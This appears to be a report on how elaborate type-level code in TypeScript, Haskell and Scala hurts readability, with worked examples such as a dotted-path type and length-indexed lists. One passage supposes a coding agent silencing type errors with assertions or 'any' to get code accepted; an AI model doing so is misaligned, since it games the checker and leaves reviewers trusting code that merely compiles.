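# Elaborate type-level programming as a readability hazard in generated code

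## What is type-level programming, and what do ordinary types do for a reader?

Type-level programming means writing types that compute other types, by branching, looping or searching, while a compiler checks a program and before it runs. Ordinary types help people read code because they record in a few words what a function accepts and returns. But readers have to work through a type with branches and loops as they would any other program, and that can take more time than the type saves. Haskell and Scala had such techniques before TypeScript existed. More recently, language models have begun to write code that may contain such types, and people then have to approve it.

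TypeScript, Microsoft's extension of JavaScript, is a convenient language for examples. It adds a notation for types, which JavaScript lacks. In August 2025 it became the most used language on the code-hosting service GitHub, ahead of Python and JavaScript, according to the company's article *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages*.

### What a reader gets from an ordinary type

Every value supports some operations and not others. For example, a program can convert text to uppercase but cannot call it as a function. In plain JavaScript, programmers find out whether a line respects these limits by running it. A static type describes a value before the program runs, and a type checker is a program that checks the code against these descriptions. TypeScript's checker is part of its compiler and also runs in the editor, where it shows errors while the programmer is still writing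 the code.

Some of the descriptions come from annotations, which programmers write after a name and a colon. TypeScript's *The Basics*, the opening chapter of the language's handbook, has a function that greets a person on a given date. A slight variant of it begins:

```ts
function greet(person: string, date: Date): string
```

This line, which lists the function's inputs and output, is its signature. It tells a reader, without opening the body, that `greet` needs a piece of text and a date object, in that order, and returns text. The annotation also helps catch a mistake that most readers would miss. In JavaScript, `Date()` returns text and `new Date()` returns a date object, so a call that passes `Date()` looks right but fails the type check.

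A signature leaves out much of what a function does. A function that deletes a person's account and returns a confirmation message could have the same signature as one that deletes nothing. A signature also doesn't guard against bad data. The compiler removes all type annotations when it turns TypeScript into JavaScript, so the checker compares code only with other code, not with the data a server returns.

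Annotations are often optional because the checker can infer many types from context, and an editor shows the inferred type when the cursor rests on a name. TypeScript's *Everyday Types* mentions that some codebases write out return types anyway, as documentation or to prevent accidental changes. Someone reading a change as plain text, outside an editor, sees only the types that the author wrote out.

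Type parameters, also called generics, can express how a function's output type depends on its input type, which a plain annotation cannot. They are placeholders that the checker fills with a concrete type at each use. TypeScript's *More on Functions* introduces them with a function that returns the first element of a list. If the list is declared to hold anything, the result may be anything. With the signature `first<Item>(list: Item[]): Item | undefined`, where the bar means "or", a list of text yields text, a list of numbers yields a number, and an empty list yields `undefined`, JavaScript's value for something missing. The chapter advises using as few type parameters as possible, because one that doesn't connect two values only makes the function harder to read.

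### One function at three levels of precision

Take a function `get(object, key)` that returns whatever an object holds under a given name. Suppose that `user` is an object with two properties, a `name` that is text and an `age` that is a number. Then `get(user, "age")` should return the age. The work that the function does is the same in everything that follows, and only the types differ. The loosest way to write it is the `any` version:

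```ts
function get(object: any, key: any): any {
  return object[key];
}
```

The type `any` turns off checking for a value. The checker still counts the arguments, so it rejects `get(user)`, but it rejects almost nothing else. It accepts the misspelled `get(user, "agee")` and the reversed `get("age", user)`, which both return `undefined` at runtime without an error. Because the result is also `any`, the checker accepts whatever the caller does next. For example, `get(user, "age").toUpperCase()` passes the checker but crashes at runtime because numbers have no such method.

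The signature is very easy to read, but a reader learns almost nothing from it. To find out what a particular call returns, they have to trace what the object and key are at that point, then check whether later code treats the result accordingly. TypeScript's *Generics* describes the underlying problem: when a function typed with `any` is passed a number, the information that it was a number is lost by the time the function returns.

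The `unknown` version asks for an object and admits ignorance about the result:

```ts
function get(object: object, key: string): unknown {
  return (object as Record<string, unknown>)[key];
}
```

As a type, `object` means anything that is not a primitive value such as text, a number or null. A value of type `unknown` can be anything, like one of type `any`, but the checker allows hardly any operation on it until the code has tested what it is. Marius Schulz, who writes about TypeScript, describes the move from `any` to `unknown` as flipping the default from permitting everything to permitting almost nothing. The checker now rejects both the swapped arguments and `get(user, "age") + 1`. It still accepts `"agee"` because the key can be any text.

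Each caller therefore has to write something like `if (typeof age === "number")` before using the result. A reader can see that test, and unlike a type, it runs against the real data. They must still work out whether the property exists and whether the test suits what the object holds. If another part of the program had saved the age as text, the test would fail and the code behind it would never run, with no error. The function body is also a little worse. A strict checker doesn't allow looking up an arbitrary name on a bare `object`, so the phrase beginning with `as` makes it treat the value as a set of named entries of unknown type, and the reader has to trust that this is correct.

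The generic version ties the key to the object and the result to the key:

```ts
function get<T, K extends keyof T>(object: T, key: K): T[K] {
  return object[key];
}
```

`T` stands for the type of the object and `K` for the type of the key. `keyof T` is the set of property names of `T`, and `K extends keyof T` restricts the key to that set. `T[K]` is the type of the property named by `K`, written to resemble `object[key]`. For the call `get(user, "age")`, the checker fills in `T` with a type that has a text `name` and a numeric `age`. `keyof T` is then `"name" | "age"`, `K` is `"age"`, and `T[K]` is `number`. TypeScript's *Advanced Types*, an older handbook page with the same function under another name, adds that `keyof` updates automatically, so if someone adds an `email` property to the type, `"email"` becomes a legal key without any change to `get`.

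Now the checker rejects `"agee"`, the swapped arguments, and the attempt to convert an age to uppercase. A reader of a call has almost nothing to work out, because the result has the type of the property named in quotation marks. The definition is harder to read, because its notation takes some learning. Execute Program, an online programming course, asks its students to supply a missing `extends keyof` in this function. But a programmer reads the definition once and the calls many times, and both type parameters pass the handbook's test, since each connects two things.

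The extra precision causes problems at some calls. If the key is in a variable whose type is just `string`, the generic version rejects it, even where the programmer can see that the name is valid. *Why doesn't TypeScript properly type Object.keys?* shows the same problem in code that loops over an object's own property names. The built-in function returns the names as plain strings, which the checker will not accept as keys. The reason is that TypeScript requires an object to have the properties its type lists but does not forbid others, so the loop may reach names that the type doesn't list. Programmers usually get around this by asserting that the list has the narrower type, which removes the error but not the possibility of unlisted names.

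In the essay *Hyper-Typing*, Scanferla, a software consultant who is wary of complex types, makes a similar change to a function that prints a property. The loose version has to test whether the property exists, but the strict version drops that test because the type checker guarantees the property, at least for calls from checked code. The stricter signature is still very understandable, as Scanferla says. Programmers have also written a fourth version of `get`, which accepts a dotted path such as `"user.age"` and returns the type at the end of the path, which requires more than looking up a single name.

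### Where types begin to compute

One could say that `keyof T` already computes something, since it derives one type from another. A more useful line runs between looking a type up and making decisions about it. This example, adapted from TypeScript's *Mapped Types*, falls on the far side:

```ts
type PersonalFields<T> = {
  [P in keyof T]: T[P] extends { personal: true } ? true : false;
};
```

The square brackets form a loop over every property of `T`. A type that applies a rule to each property of another type is called a mapped type. The rule here is a conditional type, which picks one of two results by testing whether one type is assignable to another, meaning that a value of the first type can be used where the program expects the second. This one tests whether the property is marked `personal: true`. For a database record whose `name` has that mark and whose `id` does not, the checker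 produces `{ id: false; name: true }`.

That answer appears nowhere in the text, so a reader has to work through the loop mentally or have an editor do it. This takes a few seconds with two properties and one test, but it can take longer when a type calls other types or itself. In this report, an elaborate type is one whose meaning a reader can find only by working through this kind of computation or many type parameters, so the generic `get` does not count.

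Opinions differ on how much type-level programming is good for a codebase. TypeScript's *Creating Types from Types* says that combining type operators can express complex operations in a succinct, maintainable way. O'Reilly's *Chapter 15. Type Operations*, from a textbook that teaches the same operators, advises against using most of them very frequently and warns that they are difficult to read when overused. Even succinct code is slow to read if each symbol takes a long time to decode.

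### Strict checkers, coding agents and the reviewer

How precise a project's types are depends partly on what its tools accept. Strict checking means compiler and lint settings that reject code a looser setup would allow (a linter is a separate tool that flags patterns a team has ruled out). One compiler setting requires code to handle possible null values. Another reports an error wherever the checker would otherwise fall back on `any` because it has too little information. Microsoft made the strict settings the default in TypeScript 6.0 in March 2026, reasoning that most new projects want them (*Announcing TypeScript 6.0*, 2026), and kept that default in TypeScript 7.0 in July (*Announcing TypeScript 7.0*, 2026).

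Even so, the strict compiler accepts the `any` version of `get`, because its author wrote `any` explicitly. Forbidding that requires a lint rule. Under such a rule, the author must switch to the `unknown` version, write the generic one, or use an escape hatch, a construct that turns off checking at one spot. The best known is `any` itself, which TypeScript's *Any* calls the language's "escape clause". Others include type assertions, such as the `as` in the `unknown` version, and comments that suppress an error. Escape hatches have legitimate uses, and O'Reilly's *Chapter 5. Unsoundness and the any Type* treats `any` as essential for moving an old JavaScript project to TypeScript gradually.

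The author may now be a coding agent, a language model that edits files, runs tools such as the type checker, and revises its work from the results. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as continuing until the task counts as complete. It cites a survey of 128,018 active GitHub repositories in which between 22.20% and 28.66% showed traces of agent use as of February 2026. Such traces include bot accounts and co-author lines, so the count excludes agent work that left none.

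An agent's work usually reaches a project as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that maintainers review and then merge or reject. Some agents open pull requests on their own. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) compared five such agents in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*. They found that the agents describe their changes in distinct styles, and that these styles correlate with how much reviewers engage, how fast they respond and how often they merge.

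A reviewer may therefore have to approve code that no human wrote. When a colleague submits a difficult type, the reviewer can ask what it is for and assume that at least one person understood it when it was submitted. When an agent submits one, the reviewer may be the first person to understand it. Other people will probably need to understand it later, since Milanese and colleagues report a finding by Sawada and colleagues that human developers do most of the later maintenance on files that agents generate.

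GitHub's article argues that types are useful here as a safety net for code "you didn't write yourself". That is reasonable, although the article ends by inviting readers to try GitHub's own coding agent. It also relies on a second-hand figure that 94% of the compilation errors in code from language models were type-check failures. That figure covers only errors a compiler caught, so it doesn't show how much wrong code compiles.

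Code can compile even when its types are wrong. Suppose an agent gave the generic `get` the return type `T[keyof T]` instead of `T[K]`. The body still passes the type check, but `get(user, "age")` now returns "text or a number", because the signature covers every property of the object rather than just the one requested. Callers that need a number will fail the type check, and an agent might well patch each of them with an assertion. A reviewer will quickly spot the mistake if they can read the signature. Otherwise, they can rely only on the fact that the code compiles.

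This leaves three questions: when types themselves become unreadable, and to whom; whether coding agents write such types when a strict checker keeps rejecting their work, or do something else, such as writing `any`; and when more precision stops helping the reviewer. For anyone who reads many calls, the generic `get` is easily worth its few extra symbols, but it is much less obvious that the dotted-path version is worth the symbols it adds.

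## Why can a TypeScript type be harder to read than the code it describes?

The version of `get` that accepts a dotted path needs very little code. It splits the path at its dots and looks up one name after another:

```ts
function getPath(object: any, path: string): any {
  let value = object;
  for (const key of path.split(".")) value = value[key];
  return value;
}
```

If `data` holds a user whose age is 40, `getPath(data, "user.age")` returns 40. Most programmers could follow this function without knowing TypeScript. An exact return type is much harder to write, because the checker has to use the text `"user.age"` to determine the type of the value the loop will find. The programmer therefore has to write the lookup again in the language of types, which has no statements or mutable variables and relies mainly on five constructs.

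### What the type language offers

A conditional type makes a choice. In these examples, the comment after the two slashes gives the type that the checker computes:

```ts
type Describe<T> = T extends string ? "text" : "other";
type A = Describe<"hello">; // "text"
```

In the signature of `get`, `K extends keyof T` was a restriction, and a call that broke it caused an error. Here `extends` introduces a test, and failing it only leads to the second result. Conditional types can make code shorter. TypeScript's *Conditional Types* replaces a function's three signatures, one for numbers, one for text and one for either, with a single signature. The saving is larger in a library that makes the same choice in many functions.

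The keyword `infer` names a part of the type under test:

```ts
type ItemOf<T> = T extends (infer U)[] ? U : never;
type B = ItemOf<number[]>; // number
```

If `T` is a list, `U` is the type of its elements. `U` is introduced in the middle of the test and is available only in the first branch. The second branch gives `never`, the type that has no values, which programmers often use to mean "no answer".

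A template literal type builds text out of other text:

```ts
type EventName<K extends string> = `${K}Changed`;
type C = EventName<"age">; // "ageChanged"
```

When a gap in a template literal type can hold several alternatives, the checker generates every combination. Three vertical and three horizontal positions give nine strings, such as `"top-left"`. Exploring JS, a site with online programming books, quotes TypeScript's lead architect, Anders Hejlsberg, warning that such combinations quickly become very large and that a union (a type made of alternatives) must have fewer than 100,000 members. The TypeScript 4.1 release notes suggest generating long lists ahead of time or just using `string`, "which will be much simpler to comprehend".

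A template literal type can assemble text, but when it comes after `extends`, it splits text instead. TypeScript's *String Manipulation with Template Literals* splits the version number `"4.1.2"` into three parts by testing it against three `infer` names separated by dots. A reader has to notice where the template literal appears to know which it does.

Key remapping lets a mapped type rename each property as it loops:

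```ts
type Getters<T> = { [K in keyof T as `get${Capitalize<string & K>}`]: () => T[K] };
type D = Getters<{ age: number }>; // { getAge: () => number }
```

`string & K` restricts the loop to property names that are strings, since JavaScript also allows other kinds. The word `as`, which elsewhere marks a type assertion, here introduces the new name. If the new name is `never`, the property disappears from the result, and the TypeScript documentation gives this as the way to filter out properties. `never` can therefore mean either "no answer" or "delete this", depending on the type.

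Finally, a type can refer to itself:

```ts
type Innermost<T> = T extends (infer U)[] ? Innermost<U> : T;
type E = Innermost<number[][][]>; // number
```

The checker removes one layer of list at a time until none is left. Conditional types have been able to do this directly since TypeScript 4.1. Someone who looks it up may still find TypeScript's deprecated page on advanced types, which gives almost the same definition as an example of an error.

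### From "user.age" to number

The return type of `getPath` combines four of these constructs:

```ts
type PathValue<T, P extends string> =
  P extends `${infer K}.${infer R}`
    ? K extends keyof T
      ? PathValue<T[K], R>
      : never
    : P extends keyof T
      ? T[P]
      : never;
```

`T` is the type of the object and `P` is the path. If `P` contains a dot, `K` is the text before the first dot and `R` is the rest. If `K` is a property of `T`, the type calls itself on that property with `R`. Otherwise, the result is `never`. A path without a dot is a single property name, so the type looks it up directly.

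For the object type `{ user: { age: number } }` and the path `"user.age"`, the checker goes through these steps:

1. `"user.age"` contains a dot, so `K` is `"user"` and `R` is `"age"`.
2. The only property name of the object type is `"user"`, so `K` passes the second test.
3. `T["user"]` is `{ age: number }`, so the checker now needs `PathValue<{ age: number }, "age">`.
4. `"age"` has no dot, so the checker moves to the lower half of the definition.
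5. `"age"` is a property name of `{ age: number }`, and `T["age"]` is `number`.

Each step is easy, but a reader has to remember what `T` and `P` currently stand for and match each colon to its question mark. Layout can make the matching easier. 2ality's *Conditional types in TypeScript* (2025) points out that a chain of tests can stay flat, like a list of cases, when each new test is in the "no" branch, but that a test inside a "yes" branch needs indentation to be readable. `PathValue` has one nested test in a "no" branch and one in a "yes" branch.

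The loop in `getPath` does the same work in three lines, and its failures are easier to predict than those of `PathValue`. It returns `undefined` if the last name doesn't exist, and it crashes if an earlier one doesn't.

### Wrong answers without an error

Suppose a caller misspells the path as `"user.agee"`. With the plain generic `get`, a misspelled key was an error at the call. Here the checker accepts the call because `P` can be any string. The final test then fails, and the resulting type is `never`.

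A reader might expect `never` to stop the program from compiling, but it often does the opposite. Since no value has the type `never`, the checker sees no harm in using one anywhere. Both of these lines pass:

```ts
const age: number = getPath(data, "user.agee");
const name: string = getPath(data, "user.agee");
```

At runtime, both variables hold `undefined`. In assignments like these, the elaborate type offers no more protection than `any`, and less than the `unknown` version of `get`, which would have forced the caller to test the result. The compiler reports an error only if the code uses a method on the result, as in `getPath(data, "user.agee").toFixed()`. The message is that `toFixed` does not exist on type `never`, with no mention of the path.

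Restricting `P` to the valid paths turns the typo into a proper error and lets an editor suggest those paths. But computing them takes a second recursive type that lists every property at every depth, so a reader then has two recursive types to understand.

Correct paths can fail too. If the `user` property is optional, as in `{ user?: { age: number } }`, the path `"user.age"` gives `never`, although most people would expect `number | undefined`. The result depends on two rules in different parts of the documentation. With strict null checks on, an optional property automatically includes `undefined`, so `T["user"]` is `{ age: number } | undefined`. And code can only use the properties that every member of a union has. `undefined` has no properties, so `keyof` gives `never`, which doesn't include `"age"`. With strict null checks off, the same type gives `number`, so the answer also depends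 on a setting in another file.

One extra line at the top of the definition, before the test for a dot, repairs this:

```ts
  T extends undefined ? undefined :
```

The result is now `number | undefined` because of distribution. When the type to the left of `extends` is a bare type parameter and the caller supplies a union, the checker runs the test separately for each member and joins the results. In the repaired version, `{ age: number }` leads to `number` and `undefined` leads to `undefined`. This would surprise a reader who knows only that a conditional type picks one of two results, because the line seems to return either `undefined` or the rest of the calculation.

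No symbol marks distribution. TypeScript's documentation gives the example of a type that turns its input into a list. Given `string | number`, the distributing version produces `string[] | number[]`, a list of strings or a list of numbers. Putting square brackets around each side of the `extends` test turns distribution off and produces `(string | number)[]`, a list that can mix the two. The brackets look like list notation, so a reader can't tell from the line that they change how the checker handles unions. Even `boolean` can trigger distribution, because the checker treats it as the union of `true` and `false`.

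Distribution also applies to the path. If a program chooses between `"user.age"` and `"user.name"`, the checker processes each path separately and gives the union of both property types, which is what the programmer would want. But if the second path is instead the misspelled `"user.agee"`, the first gives `number` and the second gives `never`. Adding `never` to a union changes nothing, so the result is `number`, and even a careful reader who checks the type in an editor can't see the typo from it.

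Two types that do nearly the same job can also give different results. Soul-Master's *Strongly-typed deep path*, published on GitHub in 2020, defines a type similar to `PathValue`. It starts by giving `never` for any path whose text isn't known in advance, whereas `PathValue` usually does so only after its other tests fail. It also checks whether the whole path is a property name before it looks for a dot. If an object has a property literally named `"app.version"`, Soul-Master's type finds it, while `PathValue` looks for `app` and gives `never`. The correct order depends on how the function looks up the path, so a reader has to go back to the function.

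### The checker does not check the function body

With its exact return type, `getPath` looks like this:

```ts
function getPath<T, P extends string>(object: T, path: P): PathValue<T, P> {
  let value: any = object;
  for (const key of path.split(".")) value = value[key];
  return value;
}
```

The loop still has to use `any` to turn off the check on its result, because the checker can't confirm that the loop returns what the signature describes. Inside the function, `T` and `P` are unknown, so the checker can't evaluate `PathValue<T, P>` until a call supplies both. The method `split` also returns an ordinary array of strings, whose type doesn't record which names it contains.

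If someone deleted the loop, the function would return the whole object, but it would still type-check and every caller would still see `number`. A lint rule against `any` doesn't solve this, because the author can use `unknown` instead and end with `return value as PathValue<T, P>`, an equally unproven assertion. A reviewer who wants to rely on the signature has to understand both the type and the loop, then compare them.

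The repaired `PathValue` can still differ from the code it describes. For a missing user, the type gives `undefined`, but the loop crashes when it tries to look up `age` on `undefined`. The author also has to change `value[key]` to `value?.[key]`, which returns `undefined` instead of crashing, but TypeScript reports no error if `value[key]` is left unchanged.

People can easily learn about conditional types without meeting this problem, because many examples leave out the function body. The function in the TypeScript handbook's chapter on conditional types throws "unimplemented", one in the TypeScript 4.1 release notes throws "not implemented", and Soul-Master declares a function with no body at all. InfoQ (2025) quotes a Reddit user who had often needed a type assertion in such functions, had never seen this documented, and had always assumed the mistake was theirs.

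The TypeScript team has tried to improve how the compiler checks functions with conditional return types. *Announcing TypeScript 5.8 Beta* (Rosenwasser, 2025) describes a function that asks a user to pick from a list and returns one string or a list of strings, depending on an argument. A conditional return type gives callers the right type for each kind of request. But the compiler rejected both `return` statements in the body, even though they were correct, so programmers had to add an assertion to each. With those assertions in place, the compiler reported no error even if the two statements were swapped and a request for one item returned a list.

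The beta added a check that caught the swapped statements. The check evaluated the conditional type separately in each branch of the function, using what the branch's `if` test had established about the argument. *TypeScript 5.8 Checks Runtime Code for Conditional Types!*, written by a maintainer of library code, describes it as a welcome solution to one of the writer's biggest problems.

Microsoft (2025) removed the feature before the final release of 5.8 a month later, aiming to ship a revised version in 5.9. The final release kept a smaller check for `return` statements that choose between two values. Previously, if one of the two was `any`, the whole expression became `any` and the compiler ignored a mistake in the other. In an example from InfoQ, a function should return a parsed web address but sometimes returns plain text, and 5.8 reports the error. A programmer can test whether a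 particular compiler version can check a conditional return type by deleting the assertions from a function that is known to be correct. If errors appear, the compiler was relying on the assertions instead of checking the return type itself.

The beta's check would not have helped with `getPath`. It required a parameter restricted to a fixed set of alternatives, and a conditional type that tests for them one by one and ends in `never`. A path can be any text, and `PathValue` takes it apart with `infer`. Rosenwasser also showed that the list-picking function could replace its conditional type with a lookup table that has one row for each kind of request. A reader can understand that table at a glance. `getPath` can't use such a table, because no table of fixed size can list the paths of every possible object.

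### Few tools for reading types

A programmer can step through confusing ordinary code in a debugger and inspect each variable, but TypeScript has no standard debugger for types. The nearest substitute is to copy an intermediate step into a new type alias, such as `type Step = PathValue<{ age: number }, "age">`, and hover over its name in an editor. That works for `PathValue`, but the reader has to know which step to copy and have the project open.

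Authors also can't freely name intermediate results in types, though doing so is one of the main ways to make ordinary code readable. Effective TypeScript's *Generic Tips Part 3* gives an example from a web server library, where one function signature repeats the same expression for the response type three times. A separate helper type could replace the expression, but the restrictions on its parameters would have to be repeated. The author could instead add a type parameter with the expression as its default value. The article calls this "gross and potentially confusing", since users may think they need to supply a value for the parameter. A long list of type parameters may therefore include some that are really local variables but look the same as the rest.

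Tests would help, and they exist. 2ality writes them with two helper types, `Assert` and `Equal`, which cause a compile error if a computed type isn't the expected one. A test for `PathValue` fits on one line:

```ts
type Test = Assert<Equal<PathValue<{ user: { age: number } }, "user.age">, number>>;
```

This test is easier to read than the definition because it shows an input and an output. A second test with an optional `user` would have exposed the unexpected `never`. But a project has to write or import the helpers, and an ordinary test of `getPath` would pass whether `PathValue` was right or wrong, because the compiler removes all the types before the JavaScript runs.

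Editor hovers can show the computed result of a particular call, which is often all a reader needs. For large types, they can show only a name that doesn't describe the contents, or a long expansion that the editor cuts off. Expandable hovers, which Microsoft lists among the editor features of TypeScript 7.0, let a programmer open up a named type one layer at a time. They make it easier to see what a type contains, but they don't show why the checker arrived at it.

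Error messages also get harder to read as a type grows. In TypeScript's alignment example, a call with `"top-middel"` produces a message that lists all nine permitted strings. A list of nine helps the programmer find the right one, but it would be hard to find among a few hundred.

Recursive types can also fail because of their depth. The compiler stops at an internal limit and reports that the type is "excessively deep and possibly infinite". Apart from this limit, conditional types and recursion make the type language Turing complete, so it can express any computation that an ordinary programming language can. No compiler can determine for every such computation whether it will end, which is why the compiler needs a limit and why the error says "possibly". A person can see that `PathValue` always ends, because each step removes one name from the path, but they have to reason about it as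 they would about any recursive program.

Because of the limit, a recursive type may work on a small example and fail on a larger one. The advice in TypeScript's notes is therefore to use recursive types "responsibly and sparingly", and to avoid them altogether rather than write one that fails on realistic input. Recursive types can also slow down type checking. According to the same notes, modelling the Fibonacci sequence in types might be fun but doesn't belong in a published package.

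A new compiler version occasionally changes what a type computes. Before TypeScript 7.0, a type that separated the first character from the rest of a string would cut an emoji into two meaningless halves, because JavaScript stores most emoji as two units. Version 7.0 keeps the emoji whole, which is more sensible, but some unedited types that count the length of a string now give a different number.

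### A type with 17 parameters

A type can also be hard to read because it is very large. In *Hyper-Typing*, Scanferla describes trying to find out what information TanStack Form, a library for web forms, keeps about each field. Once a programmer supplies a form's default values, the library's types give every field, however deeply nested, the right type when the program reads, changes or validates it.

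To see what a field's `meta` property contained, Scanferla inspected its type in the example from the library's documentation. The type, `FieldMeta`, had 17 type parameters. It combined two other types, each with the same 17 parameters, and only those two listed the properties. The declaration file was also badly formatted. After reformatting it and studying it for a couple of minutes, Scanferla began to understand it and found nothing especially obscure.

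`FieldMeta` and `PathValue` are hard to read for different reasons. `PathValue` has only two parameters, but the reader has to trace a calculation. With `FieldMeta`, the reader mostly has to get past a lot of material to reach a short list of properties. Better formatting and expandable hovers would help with `FieldMeta` but do little for `PathValue`. Scanferla's account is one experienced programmer's report about one library, and someone who uses TanStack Form every day would presumably learn where to look.

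The difficulty grows when programmers have to write such a type themselves, for example to pass a field to a function of their own, because they then need to supply or forward its parameters. Scanferla often gives up and converts the value to `any`, which he says loses more type safety than the elaborate types had added.

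## What makes type-level code in Haskell and Scala hard to follow?

Haskell is a functional language whose main compiler, GHC, has a large set of optional type-level features. Scala mixes functional and object-oriented programming. Types in both languages can branch and recurse much as `PathValue` does, and a reader has to trace them in the same way. But both compilers also use types to choose which code runs, so a reader who skips the types may not know what a line does.

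### A list that carries its length

The type of an ordinary Haskell list, such as `[Int]`, gives the type of the elements but not how many there are. Asking an empty list for its first element therefore passes the type checker and crashes at runtime. Programmers can prevent this by putting the length in the type. This definition comes, lightly adapted, from Eisenberg and Weirich (2012), in *Dependently Typed Programming with Singletons*:

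```haskell
data Nat = Zero | Succ Nat

data Vec :: Type -> Nat -> Type where
  VNil  :: Vec a Zero
  VCons :: a -> Vec a n -> Vec a (Succ n)
```

The first line defines the natural numbers. A number is either zero or the successor of another number, so two is `Succ (Succ Zero)`. Normally these would be values that a program computes with, but a GHC extension called data kinds lets programmers use them inside types as well. (A kind classifies types in the way that a type classifies values.)

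`Vec` is a generalized algebraic data type, or GADT. Constructors are the functions that build a type's values. In an ordinary data type they all return the same general type, but in a GADT each can return a more specific one. `VNil` builds an empty list of length `Zero`, and `VCons` adds an element to the front of a list of length `n` to give one of length `Succ n`. A safe `head` function can then require a `Vec a (Succ n)`, so passing it an empty list is a type error.

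Joining two lists requires addition on types, which a type family provides. A type family is a function from types to types:

```haskell
type family Plus (n :: Nat) (m :: Nat) :: Nat where
  Plus Zero     m = m
  Plus (Succ n) m = Succ (Plus n m)

append :: Vec a n -> Vec a m -> Vec a (Plus n m)
append VNil           second = second
append (VCons x rest) second = VCons x (append rest second)
```

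The signature of `append` is pleasant to read, since it gives the length of the result as the sum of the two input lengths. GHC also checks the function body against it, which TypeScript could not do for `getPath`. If the first list is empty, `n` is `Zero`, so the result must have length `m`, which is the length of `second`. Otherwise, the result needs one more element than the recursive call returns, and `VCons` adds it. GHC would reject a version that left out the second list or lost an element, but it would accept one that returned the right number of elements in the wrong order.

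`append` matches `Plus` only because both work through their first argument. If `Plus` counted down its second argument, the arithmetic would still be correct, but GHC would reject `append` because it couldn't simplify `Plus Zero m` until `m` is known. Joining the two lists in the opposite order gives the length `Plus m n`, which GHC doesn't recognise as equal to `Plus n m`. Lindley and McBride (2013) explain in *Hasochism* that such algebraic facts don't follow from computation alone, so the programmer has to supply evidence for them. A reader may therefore find a proof about addition in the middle of list-handling code.

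### Extra machinery for `filter`

The function `filter` keeps the elements that pass a test. The length of its result depends on the elements themselves, which the checker doesn't have. The result is a list of *some* length, and Eisenberg, Duboc and colleagues (2021), in *An Existential Crisis Resolved*, show that Haskell programmers have to define another data type to express this. With the `Vec` above, it looks like this:

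```haskell
data ExVec a where
  MkEV :: Vec a n -> ExVec a

filter :: (a -> Bool) -> Vec a n -> ExVec a
filter p VNil = MkEV VNil
filter p (VCons x xs)
  | p x, MkEV v <- filter p xs = MkEV (VCons x v)
  | otherwise                  = filter p xs
```

`ExVec` hides the length because `n` appears in the argument type of `MkEV` but not in its result type. When an element passes the test, `filter` has to unwrap the result of the recursive call, add the element and wrap it all again. Callers have to unwrap the result too. This extra work adds little, because an `ExVec` gives no more information about its length than an ordinary list does, and a `filter` that always returned an empty result would still type-check.

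The wrapper also changes how the program runs. Haskell normally computes a list only as far as needed, so taking the first two results of an ordinary `filter` stops after two matches. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that in the wrapped version, unwrapping forces the whole recursive call to finish first, so the function goes through the entire list and uses stack space in proportion to its length. They propose an extension to Haskell that would remove both the wrapper and this forced evaluation. *Sound and Complete Bidirectional Typechecking for Higher-Rank Polymorphism* (2016) had already described a type system in which `filter` needs no wrapper.

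Other functions need a length at runtime, after the types are erased. Eisenberg and Weirich write a function `nth` that returns the element at a given position and rejects positions past the end at compile time. The position has to be in the type, so the checker can compare it with the length, and in a value, so the program can count down to it. They connect the two with a singleton type, which has exactly one value for each type-level number. The program then contains three kinds of natural number and needs three definitions of "less than". Their library generates the duplicates, but they report that they still had to keep its definitions in mind to get their code to compile.

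Some type-level code includes arguments that exist only to help the type checker. Lindley and McBride wrote a function that cuts a list in two at a given position, and it compiled. When they simplified it to return only the first piece, they got an error message of about twenty lines, starting with "Could not deduce (n2 ~ (n1 :+ n0))". The length of the discarded piece no longer appeared in the result, so GHC could not infer it. They fixed this by adding an argument of type `Proxy n`, which holds no data and only specifies that length for the type checker. A reader sees the function pass this argument along at every step without ever using it. Code like this is one reason some Haskell programmers argue for keeping to a simpler part of the language.

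### Evaluation without a fixed order

A reader can work out `Plus` by hand because there is only one thing to do at each step. When a type family has several arguments, the order can matter. Richard Eisenberg, a long-standing contributor to GHC, gives an example in *Type level seq* (2018), shown here with longer names:

```haskell
type family Endless where
  Endless = Succ Endless

type family Choose flag n where
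  Choose True  n = Int
  Choose False n = Char
```

Simplifying `Endless` never finishes, but GHC accepts `Choose True Endless` as `Int` because the first argument alone determines the result. `Choose (Not False) Endless` should also be `Int`, since `Not False` is `True`. But GHC has to simplify `Not False` before it can apply `Choose`, so it simplifies both arguments, and its evaluation stack overflows.

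According to Eisenberg, type families have "no specific order of operation, at all". In an earlier message, *Type-level lazy bool operations* (2015), he called the order "totally undefined and arbitrary" and said GHC chooses it based on what might be most efficient. *Type Families in Haskell*, a guide from Serokell, a company that works on GHC, also says the rules are undefined and concludes that nobody can reason about how much time or memory a type family will take. A commenter in a Haskell forum thread says the order has changed between GHC releases.

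This rarely affects which answer a reader should expect, but it does affect whether the compiler will reach it. *Type-level programming is still programming* (2026) describes a library for tables of data that uses types to catch misspelled column names. The library's author showed it to a friend using credit card data with 31 columns. A misspelled name produced an error immediately, as intended, but the correct version hung and eventually ran out of memory. The author first suspected the runtime code and spent a while optimising it, then added trace messages to every stage of the program. None appeared, because the type checker had never finished.

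The cause was a type family that goes through the columns one by one and keeps those used for grouping. In outline:

```haskell
Keep keys (col : rest) =
  If (IsElem col keys) (col : Keep keys rest) (Keep keys rest)
```

GHC evaluated both branches of this conditional before choosing between them. Most people would expect it to work like any `if`, testing each column and following one branch, for a total of 31 steps. Since each branch contains a recursive call, every column doubled the work, and 31 columns needed 2³¹ evaluations, or more than two billion. The author had tested the library on a table with 10 columns, which needed only 1,024. Moving the choice into a helper type family, with one equation for `True` and one for `False`, made the work proportional to the number of columns. The post doesn't explain why the same pipeline caused no trouble when the author built it as a compiled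 program instead of typing it at GHC's interactive prompt.

Olshansky, whose question about `If` Eisenberg had answered in 2015, had already reported in *Type family If is too strict* that a type-level division of 100 by 9 hung for the same reason. He had found the helper workaround by then. The user goldfire replied with nothing better and concluded that GHC needed a proper definition of how types reduce.

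### Code that the compiler finds

So far, types have only accepted or rejected code. Type classes let them select it. A type class gives one function name different code for different types, and each piece of code is called an instance. For example, the same `==` can compare numbers or text. *An introduction to typeclass metaprogramming* treats type classes as programs that take a type and return runtime code. One of its examples is `flatten`, which turns a nested list of any depth into a flat one:

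```haskell
instance (ElementOf [a] ~ a) => Flatten [a] where
  flatten x = x

instance {-# OVERLAPPING #-} Flatten [a] => Flatten [[a]] where
  flatten x = flatten (concat x)
```

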